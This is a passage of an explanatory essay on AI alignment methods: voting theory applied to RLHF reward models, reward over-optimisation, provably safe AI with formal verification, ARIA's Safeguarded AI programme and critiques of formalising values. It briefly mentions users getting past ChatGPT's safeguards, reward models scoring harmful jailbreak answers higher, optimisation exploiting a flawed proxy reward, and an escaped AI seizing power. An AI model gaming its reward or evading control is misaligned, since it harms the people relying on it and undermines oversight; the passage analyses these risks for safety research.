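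Annotators can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If 21 of the 60 people who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 59.5% and A wins with 60%.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's income. In their main example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of the students who give feedback come from high-income families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose they make up 80% of the students giving feedback and each loses one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 20 units. Mentioning the grant would then benefit students by an average of 3.2 units, but the chatbot learns to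 leave it out because 80% of the comparisons go against it.

Comparisons record which response people prefer, not how much they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking of responses by average benefit from such data, however much there is. Bradley-Terry fitting does recover it when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response.

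Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to annotators. In one of Anthropic's datasets, annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on these data, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments gave the harmful answer the higher score 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at identifying helpful responses. A model trained on both halves gave the harmful answer the higher score 25.1% of the time.

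The proposed alternative predicts a range of scores for each response, which is wide where the two kinds of judgment conflict. In one version, judging responses by the bottom of the range reduced the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without making the model worse at recognising helpful responses.

### Impossibility results and modest axioms

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published the most famous theorem about voting. It applies to any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. No such rule can at once respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options using only people's preferences between those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) mentions that the theorem can be used to prove that no AI system can treat all its users and supervisors equally.

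Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because the Borda count gives every annotator the same weight. It violates the condition about pairs instead. A beats B by 60 to 40 when they are the only options, but B comes first once C is added. Like the impossibility theorems about fair prediction, Arrow's theorem shows that certain properties conflict, but it does not determine which of them a developer should keep.

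Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward models against two less demanding axioms:

- **Pareto optimality.** If every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it does so.

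The Borda count satisfies the first axiom but not the second, as the example with A, B and C shows. Real reward models must also score responses that nobody has compared, so they cannot give each response a score of its own. Ge and colleagues therefore describe each response with a list of numerical features and make its reward a weighted sum of them. They also assume that each annotator ranks responses by some weighted sum of these features. They prove that, under these conditions, Bradley-Terry fitting can violate both axioms, as can any method that minimises a similar convex measure of error.

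An example with four responses and two features shows how this happens. 60 annotators value a response at twice its first feature plus its second, while 40 care only that the first feature is as low as possible.

| Response | Features | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 500, 0 | 1,000 | −500 | 0.49 |
| L | 400, 100 | 900 | −400 | 0.32 |
| M | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
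| N | −1, 3 | 1 | 1 | −0.003 |

All 100 annotators prefer N to M, but the fitted reward ranks N last because it gives a negative weight to the second feature, which no annotator dislikes. The two groups of annotators disagree about every pair except M and N, and the reward fits those disagreements best when L's score is around 60% of K's. L has 80% as much of the first feature as K, so the fit uses a negative weight on the second feature to lower L's score further. N has slightly more of the second feature than M, so this weight also lowers N's score more than M's.

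*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that Pareto optimality can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether a polynomial of any fixed degree or a simple neural network of any fixed width with suitable limits on its parameters. Changing the data helps more. If the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly, and the two responses in each comparison are always the same distance apart, a weighted-sum reward satisfies Pareto optimality under some further assumptions, though majority consistency can still fail.

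Other researchers change the rule. Ge and colleagues designed one that fills the ranking from the top. At each step it picks the response that wins the most majority contests, among those that a weighted sum could place there, and it never puts a response above one that everyone prefers. This satisfies both axioms if each annotator ranks by a weighted sum. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop that assumption in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They add a small correction to each response's score, just large enough to satisfy the axioms. A developer cannot compute these corrections for new responses, so only the weighted sum is usable in practice. On a real dataset, their weighted sum violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than Bradley-Terry fitting. They also found a correctable error in Ge and colleagues' impossibility proof.

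These theorems show that violations can happen, not that they are common or serious. The counterexamples rely on two nearly identical responses, like M and N, and ranking those two wrongly does little harm. Hundreds of annotators also seldom all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response that is worse than another on all three could then get the higher reward, and a company that had published those principles would find this hard to defend.

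### Lotteries, lost utility and representation

Sometimes no ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of responses. If three equal groups rank A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A *maximal lottery* handles such cycles by giving each response a probability of being chosen, such that no other set of probabilities would beat it, on average, in a head-to-head vote. Here it gives each response a one-third chance. With the original 60 and 40 annotators, it always chooses A. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models, by training a model whose responses no rival model's would beat on average.

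Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared this method with RLHF by how much average utility each can lose. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, where β measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. At β = 5, a person picks the response they value more 99% of the time if the two utilities are 1 and 0, but 62% of the time if they differ by only 0.1.

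Some loss of utility is unavoidable. Suppose that β is 5, that a fifth of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and that everyone else values A at 0 and B at 0.1. Each response wins about half of the comparisons, so the data would look the same if the names were swapped. But A's average utility is 0.2 and B's is 0.08. If there were many responses like B and only one like A, a method would nearly always choose a response like B and achieve 40% of the possible utility.

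Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

**(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),**

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. Maximal lotteries and Nash learning achieve exactly this. RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as high when β is large. It can even grow exponentially with β when training keeps the model close to its starting point, as developers normally do. That last result depends on annotators comparing responses in very different proportions from those the starting model produces, and it is not known whether RLHF does as badly when the proportions match.

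Gölz and colleagues call high average utility a minimal requirement, and it is not the same as fair representation. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Telling the responses apart takes more than one comparison from each person, though two can be enough under certain conditions.

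A maximal lottery may also ignore a large minority. In the original example, it always chooses A, the last choice of 40 people. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal that instead trains several reward models and weights them so that together they reproduce how people split on each pair. In the example, two models weighted 60 to 40 would do this exactly. A chatbot that picked between them at random for each conversation, using those weights, would answer A 60% of the time and B 40%. It could also show users both responses or let them choose a model. The weights do not determine which of these options is fairest, and for a question about medicine, random selection could be a poor way to respect a minority.

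### What an axiom adds to a claim of fair representation

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* that AI companies often say RLHF aligns their models with human values. A company whose reward model satisfied both of Ge and colleagues' axioms might go further and say that the model represents people fairly. The axioms would support part of that claim, since the reward model could not override its annotators when they all agreed. But an axiom applies to a given set of voters, options and preferences, and the company has settled all three beforehand.

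The voters are often paid crowdworkers. If a company happened to recruit 40 people from the first group in the example and 60 from the second, most of them would prefer B to A, and a rule could satisfy the same axioms but reach the opposite result. A bigger sample does not solve this. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, used 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people to build a system for deciding whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. Those people were visitors to the Moral Machine website, not a sample of everyone such cars might hit, so the coverage assumption, described in the earlier cases, is in doubt.

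The question put to annotators may be unclear too. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote an influential RLHF paper in which crowdworkers were mostly free to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Two annotators who disagree may have different values or may just have understood the question differently, and it is impossible to tell which from their votes alone.

Stated preferences may also not always deserve authority. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite experiments in which evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. If every annotator prefers a fluent but false answer to a clumsy but true one, Pareto optimality requires the reward model to prefer the false answer too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel concludes that social choice seems unable to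 settle the deeper questions of whose interests count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

According to Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make the related criticism that aggregating people's preferences does not remove the moral choice and may only move it elsewhere. The example with A, B and C supports this criticism. A developer who leaves the choice between A and B to a vote still has to choose between the Borda count, which selects B, and majority rule, which selects A.

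Gabriel and Keeling (2025) accept that people will keep disagreeing about values. They propose aligning AI with principles that people reach through a fair process, which would give the principles their legitimacy. Großmann replies that this replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. That is true, but it may still be progress. People who disagree deeply about abortion often accept the same election rules. This gives the losing side a reason to respect the result, which it would not have if a company had picked the answer.

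However, a good rule for counting votes is only one part of a fair process. Gabriel's earlier paper says that democratic processes can confer legitimacy because they show that people have actively endorsed certain principles. An annotator who picks the better of two paragraphs has not endorsed any principle, and most of the people who will use the model had no vote. The argument from fair process therefore supports public deliberation about a model's principles much more than it supports RLHF, even with a better voting rule.

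Researchers who apply social choice to AI usually claim less than this. Ge and colleagues present their framework as a way to compare methods and say they were not trying to outperform RLHF. Halpern and colleagues argue that voting theory makes hidden normative assumptions explicit. This is a good argument against current practice, because a developer who trains one model on many people's judgments has to combine them somehow, and using the Borda count by accident is no more neutral than choosing it. Baum and Slavkovik's criticism applies to a developer who chooses a rule deliberately and then says that the public chose it, but not to the deliberate choice itself.

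### Over-optimising a learned reward

Even a reward model that combined preferences perfectly would not guarantee a good language model, because training can magnify small differences between scores. In the standard formula, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(k × r), where r is the reward and k sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, and the rewards are the scores fitted earlier. At k = 1, the trained model gives B 51% of the time and A 38%. At k = 10, it gives B 95% of the time, although 60 of the 100 annotators preferred A. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing *preference collapse*.

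Errors in the reward model cause a different problem, because strong optimisation selects for them. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of responses correctly, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. It scores the other 1%, which are persuasive but harmful, at 2, although their true value is −1. The model ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly, so it would do well in an ordinary test. The next table shows what happens when a system generates several responses and picks the one with the highest score.

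| Responses generated | Chance of picking a harmful one | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.63 | −0.27 |

The score keeps rising, while the true value rises and then falls. Großmann cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023) that found the same pattern in language models. Gao and colleagues used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges to measure true performance throughout. As optimisation against the learned reward grew stronger, the gold model's scores rose and then fell. Großmann also cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues (2022) that optimising a proxy reward can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold.

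Developers limit the damage by penalising the model for moving far from its starting point, which amounts to keeping k small, but this also limits how much the model can learn from people's preferences. The voting axioms do not help set the penalty, because they constrain how a reward model ranks responses, not how hard a developer optimises against it. In the last example, a reward model could agree with unanimous annotators on every pair they compared and still overrate harmful responses that none of them had seen.

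## Guaranteed safe AI: world models, specifications and proofs

In 2024, seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed *guaranteed safe AI*, a programme for directly proving limits on what a trained AI does, which voting axioms do not set. A guaranteed safe system would come with a proof, or at least a reliable numerical bound, showing that it is unlikely to cause certain kinds of harm. The proof is always relative to a mathematical model of the world, so its value depends on how accurate the model is and on whether someone has specified the right harms.

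### The three components

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build the guarantee from three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which of those effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces evidence, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

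If W is the world model and φ (phi) the specification, the strongest guarantees for a system S have the form

**Pr[S violates φ, according to W] ≤ δ,**

where δ (delta) is the highest risk that society will accept. A full proof makes δ zero. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to settle the acceptable risk. They also require W to cover every future effect of the system that matters to φ, and to overstate the danger where that is feasible.

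A verifier can check each of the AI's outputs (a plan for running a power grid, for example) before it takes effect and block any that fails. Nobody has to understand the AI itself to do this.

The proposal ranks each component by strength, with world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10.

| | Weakest | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data (0) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
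| Specification | None (0) | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise (3) | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee (0) | Automated search for inputs that cause failures (4) | A proof short enough for people to read and check (10) |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, testing can show how much of the space of possible inputs remains untested. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, relative to the world model. A program of a few hundred lines can check a level 9 proof, so nobody has to read it.

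Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They conclude that developers of sufficiently risky systems should have to show quantitative guarantees, and that guaranteed safe AI may be necessary to provide them. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) goes much further, calling such systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence in its subtitle. It says they could counteract every risk in a well-known survey of AI catastrophes, including bioterrorism.

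Even if a proof is correct, its guarantee can fail in practice when the world model is wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 99% for ten steps and 37% for a thousand. This is one reason they suggest deploying a system for a limited period, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and verifying the system again before it continues.

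### A provably safe following distance

Self-driving cars offer a small example of all three components. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Intel company that makes driving systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted cars to cause at most one death per billion hours of driving, and calculated that showing this by road testing would take about 30 billion miles. Any change to the planning software would mean starting the testing again.

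Their first rule is not to hit someone from behind. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts, then brakes only as hard as the rules require. Let the rear car travel at speed v_r and the front car at v_f, let ρ (rho) be the response time, and let a be the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. If the rear car then brakes at b_r or more and the front car at b_f or less, the smallest safe gap is

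**d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),**

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 1-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The result depends heavily on the assumed braking rates.

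| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², front car at 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| Ice cuts the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² | 117 m |
| Ice cuts the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² and the front car's to 4 m/s² | 92 m |

We can prove by induction that a car following the rule never hits the one ahead. The car starts out safe. Whenever the gap shrinks to the minimum, the car responds within time ρ and then brakes until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that it doesn't hit the car ahead in the meantime, so each safe period leads to another. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked version of this result. Its proofs also apply to code compiled from the formal model.

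In this example, the world model is the set of limits on speed, response and braking, the specification is the ban on rear-end collisions, and the proof is short enough to read. Yet a car that keeps a 56.5-metre gap on an icy road, where it can brake at only 2 m/s², could hit the stationary car ahead at about 56 km/h. The theorem would still be true, but it assumes stronger braking than the ice allows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different settings on wet or icy roads, so the guarantee also depends on whether the car can tell how slippery the road is.

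### Blame and harm

With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim to guarantee that a car never *causes* a crash. They do not promise that it will never be in one, because a car hemmed in by traffic on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it, and the only sure way to avoid this is to stay parked. They base the rules on the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. For example, a driver who rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind is to blame, even though the other car is the one that hit "from behind".

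The specification is therefore based on the moral idea of blame. This makes sense for a manufacturer deciding how its cars should behave toward other people, and if every driver followed the rules and the physical assumptions held, there would be no crashes. But passengers mostly care about whether they get hurt, whoever is at fault. A fleet that causes no crashes but is involved in ten per million hours would keep the promise. A fleet that causes one crash and is involved in two others over the same time would break it, but would be safer to ride in because it has fewer crashes overall.

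The rules narrow this difference by requiring a car to avoid a crash it would not have caused, if it can do so without causing another. They cannot eliminate the difference, because a car's driving style can affect how often other people make mistakes around it. The rules also use the same test for whether a car caused a crash, whether the result is a scraped bumper or a death.

Deciding who is to blame also requires a view of normal driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) reads RSS as an obligation not to drive aggressively combined with permission to drive assertively, and says the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. Even the assumption that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² is partly a moral choice, because larger safety gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If cars are 5 metres long, a lane at 20 m/s carries about 1,170 cars an hour with 56.5-metre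 gaps, but about 830 with the 81.5-metre gaps needed to protect against a car that stops dead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose such numbers.

### Objections about modelling the physical world

Many of the dangers that guaranteed safe AI is meant to prevent involve human bodies and societies, which are much harder to model than a road with lanes and cars that obey simple laws of motion. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that strong proofs about these dangers are out of reach in the near term.

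Dickson's basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, and engineers have to estimate how well those symbols match the world. The team that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars used a formal tool to show that certain design faults could not make the software fail. The proof did not cover parachutes, dust or defective transistors. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

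He then considers one of Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples, a system that verifies whether a DNA sequence is too dangerous to make. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise says the DNA proposal would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

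Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the general objection and gave three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. If an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then accurate models are possible. And every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

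The second reply is the weakest. An attacker needs only one working plan, but a verifier has to rule out all of them. Someone can release a virus without being able to predict its course in any patient. Even if a powerful AI had an accurate model of the world, people might not be able to audit that model.

The first reply is better, but it changes what "guarantee" means. Dickson objects mainly to promises of a zero failure rate, and says that using formal models for rough estimates would be much more reasonable. A bound that accounts for the uncertainty in a model of biology is an estimate. It may still be worth having, as the history of bridges shows, but it would not justify calling a DNA machine provably safe.

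The proposal can also handle human behaviour without predicting it. The model can allow a range of behaviour and require the system to be safe whatever people do within it. RSS, for example, allows for the driver in front braking at any rate up to 8 m/s². This method is less useful for a chatbot. Someone could misuse almost any answer, so if the model allows readers to do anything with an answer, a strict verifier would block nearly everything. Narrowing the range would again require predicting how people behave.

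Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out that a driving simulator may predict one driving system's crash rate almost perfectly and be wrong about the next system's, because the new system makes some odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. A world model learned from data has the same problem whenever the AI it is used to evaluate behaves in new ways.

Defenders of the programme also say that Dickson attacks a harder task than the programme proposes. A commenter on the essay noted that Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside an approved area. The first of these could need very little biology. A machine that checks each order against a list of banned sequences can be proved never to make anything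 on the list. But a newly designed virus would not be on the list, and a customer might split a banned sequence between two machines and join the pieces. It is useful to prove that this machine will not make these sequences, but the proof leaves open whether its customers can make a weapon.

### The difficulty of verifying neural networks

Even with a perfect world model and specification, the verifier may have to reason about a neural network. Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Checking whether such a network can ever break a simple rule is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case could also be used to quickly solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

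The proof works by turning logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, each clause joins three conditions with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes

c = 1 − max(0, 1 − [x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃]),

which is 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so each variable gets a penalty,

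t = x − max(0, 2x − 1),

which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Now let the network output the sum of all the c's minus the sum of all the t's. With m clauses, the output can reach m only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Proving that the output always stays below m is therefore the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

For ordinary computer programs the limit is even stricter, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever crash. Yet people have proved that an operating-system kernel never crashes. This was possible because hardness results apply to methods that must handle *every* case, and engineers can choose to build systems they know how to verify.

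They can also accept a verifier that sometimes fails to reach an answer. Consider a network that takes an input x between −1 and 1 and outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. A quick method that bounds each unit separately gives a maximum of 1 for each, and so 2 for the total. This is enough to prove that the output stays below 3, but not that it stays below 1.5. Treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases gives the exact maximum of 1. However, each unit whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

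The quick method proves only true claims, though it may miss some. That suits a gatekeeper, which can reject whatever it cannot verify, as long as there is a safe fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe, so a verified system needs a simple backup that can bring the car to a stop.

Another approach is to have AI search for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. For example, if a controller halves a machine's distance from its target at every step, the square of that distance falls by three quarters each time. Checking this fact proves that the machine approaches its target from every starting point, without tracing each path.

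These methods are most promising for small controllers with clear physical limits. They are harder to apply to a chatbot because nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice to verify against. Even for a controller, a proof that treats the network's numbers as exact may not hold for the rounded numbers a computer uses.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under its original thesis, published in early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to use that evidence to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. The work began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

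ARIA redirected the programme in November 2025. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives two reasons: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The agency cancelled the strand on machine learning and moved the £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning models into tools for writing and checking proofs. The programme now has two parts, tools and applications, and the applications start with cybersecurity.

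Energy grids, transport and medical devices remain goals of the new thesis, and neither reason implies that the physical world is too hard to model. But cybersecurity is a much better place to start, because software comes closer than anything else to being a system of exact rules. There is also a good precedent in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, where formally verified components withstood long attempts by expert attackers to break into real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries a crew. The main obstacle was the cost of the proofs, which rose steeply with the size of the system.

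*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, one of the projects ARIA now funds. The Keystone team is building verified software for running large language models, partly because a fault could expose one customer's queries to another customer sharing the same chip. ARIA's premise for this round of funding is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", since a machine can check a proof whether a person or an AI wrote it.

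This goal is narrower than guaranteed safe AI and more credible. A verified server could keep customers' queries separate and still deliver dangerous advice from the model it runs. Verified software would help AI safety mainly by limiting what a misbehaving system can access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks proofs of security properties ninth in importance, gives the example of an AI agent that can operate only within approved systems. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* adds that an AI that escaped its developer's control might find it harder to seize power if the electricity grid were hardened beyond what ordinary threats justify. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software but denies that it is a substitute for other work on AI safety.

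### Cheap proofs and wrong specifications

In 2026 AI made proofs much easier to write. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover the compiled code, which is what computers run. According to *ProofStudio* (2026), the proofs show that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call into the libraries, cannot crash under stated assumptions about execution and limits on the input.

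That comes to about 750,000 lines of proof per entry point. Nobody has to read them, but people have to read the statement each proof establishes. "This function does not crash on inputs up to a certain size" is a valuable property, but a function that always returns the wrong answer can have it too. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) observes that AI has changed the effort needed to produce proofs but not, by itself, the effort needed to trust them.

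A specification can be wrong in several ways that a proof checker will not detect. The simplest error is to omit a requirement. A car that never moves satisfies a rule against hitting the car in front, so a specification for a useful car must also require it to make progress. Another error is to assume too much. A theorem that covers only inputs both longer and shorter than 100 bytes is true of any program, because no such inputs exist.

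A third kind of mistake comes from the formal language. In Lean, counting numbers cannot be negative, so 100 − 150 equals 0. Suppose a bank's software stores balances as counting numbers, and someone proves that no withdrawal can push a balance below zero. The proof is correct, but it would hold even if the software let a customer with £100 take out £150 and recorded a balance of zero. The right specification would require that no withdrawal exceed the balance.

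Mathematicians have met similar problems. *ProofStudio* cites work that found discrepancies between AI-generated arguments in ordinary language and their formal versions. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated manuscripts after a sign error invalidated one argument and two proofs that depended on it. Machine checking is very good at catching a sign error inside a formal proof, but it can't catch an error in the formal statement or a difference between the argument people read and the one the machine checked.

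Much software has no formal specification, as the title of Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) suggests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists translating an informal description into formal terms as the first obstacle to verification, and says that few people can do this work productively at scale. As a result, proofs still protect only a narrow set of critical components.

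Ammann expects the problem to become more prominent as AI takes over the search for proofs, because trust will then depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the new programme therefore funds tools that help people find unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticise them, and produce cases that two candidate specifications treat differently. In the banking example, a tool could show the £150 withdrawal to someone who knows how accounts work, who would see the mistake at once without reading any Lean.

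Amazon's cloud division uses a more traditional check for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. It wrote a specification in Lean and tests it against the separate program that customers use. When the two disagree, an engineer has to work out whether the specification, the program or both are wrong.

Such checks work best when people can recognise a wrong answer. They help less when people disagree about the right answer, as they might over how much risk a self-driving car may impose on pedestrians to save its passengers time. AI provers cannot make that decision easier by writing more proofs. Ammann's thesis treats it as a question for social choice and public deliberation, and includes research on how the people affected could help set acceptable risks.

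## Whether formalisation itself is at fault

When a specification turns out to be wrong, the people who wrote it may be at fault, and they could do better next time. Some critics blame formalisation itself, arguing that mathematics cannot capture values such as fairness however carefully someone translates them. Others accept that a single system can have a well-chosen property but doubt that we can learn much from this about the society that uses it. Defenders of formal methods mostly reply that formalisation is useful as long as people limit what they claim for it.

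### Values that resist formal definition

Selbst and colleagues described the formalism trap as the loss of procedure, context and room for dispute when a formula stands in for fairness. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) extends this criticism to AI safety and to robots that work around people. It argues that AI safety research often borrows doubtful assumptions from economics, such as that agents are perfectly rational, and notes that people may judge a system's reliability by how predictable it is rather than by whether anyone has verified it.

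Some of what formulas leave out can be added to them, including guarantees about procedure. A welfare office could prove that its software never stops a benefit before the recipient has had a hearing, but it could not prove that the official at the hearing listened.

The policy scholar Ben Green draws a broader contrast between formal and substantive fairness. Formal fairness concerns how a procedure treats people at the moment of decision. Substantive fairness also covers the inequalities that shaped their circumstances and the effects of the decision on their lives. A bail score with equal error rates could be formally fair even in a county that jails people mainly because they are poor.

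This divide partly follows academic disciplines. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compares 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 works from the humanities and social sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in outcomes, and 19 treated it as a formal property of software. The other works stressed history and power, and had so little to do with metrics that the study dropped its question about metrics for that group. However, 19 of the engineering reviews also defined fairness by how decisions are made, so not all engineers ignore procedure.

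A neutral-sounding term in a formula can also hide a moral assumption. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that "accuracy" is such a term, because it usually means agreement with past records. Suppose 100 Black applicants would all repay a loan, but a bank's racist records mark 30 of them as defaulters. A model that approves all 100 is right about everyone but scores only 70% against the records, while a model that repeats the bank's prejudice scores 100%. A researcher could then report that fairness lowers accuracy by 30 points, which would be false even though the mathematics was sound. Cooper and Abrams ask researchers to state their normative assumptions as carefully as their mathematical ones, so they are asking for better formal work rather than less of it.

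### The specification trap

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that training an AI to follow a formal representation of human values, such as a reward function or a written constitution, cannot by itself keep the AI aligned as it becomes more capable, meets new situations and acts more independently. The argument combines three philosophical problems.

One objection to formalisation is the gap between "is" and "ought". David Hume observed that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to happen, and records of people's preferences are facts, so they can't establish by themselves what a system ought to do. The objection is correct, but it shows only that a designer has to add a moral premise, as with any bridging assumption. If a hospital proves that its software never shows one patient's records to another, the missing premise is that the hospital ought to keep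 records private, which hardly anyone disputes.

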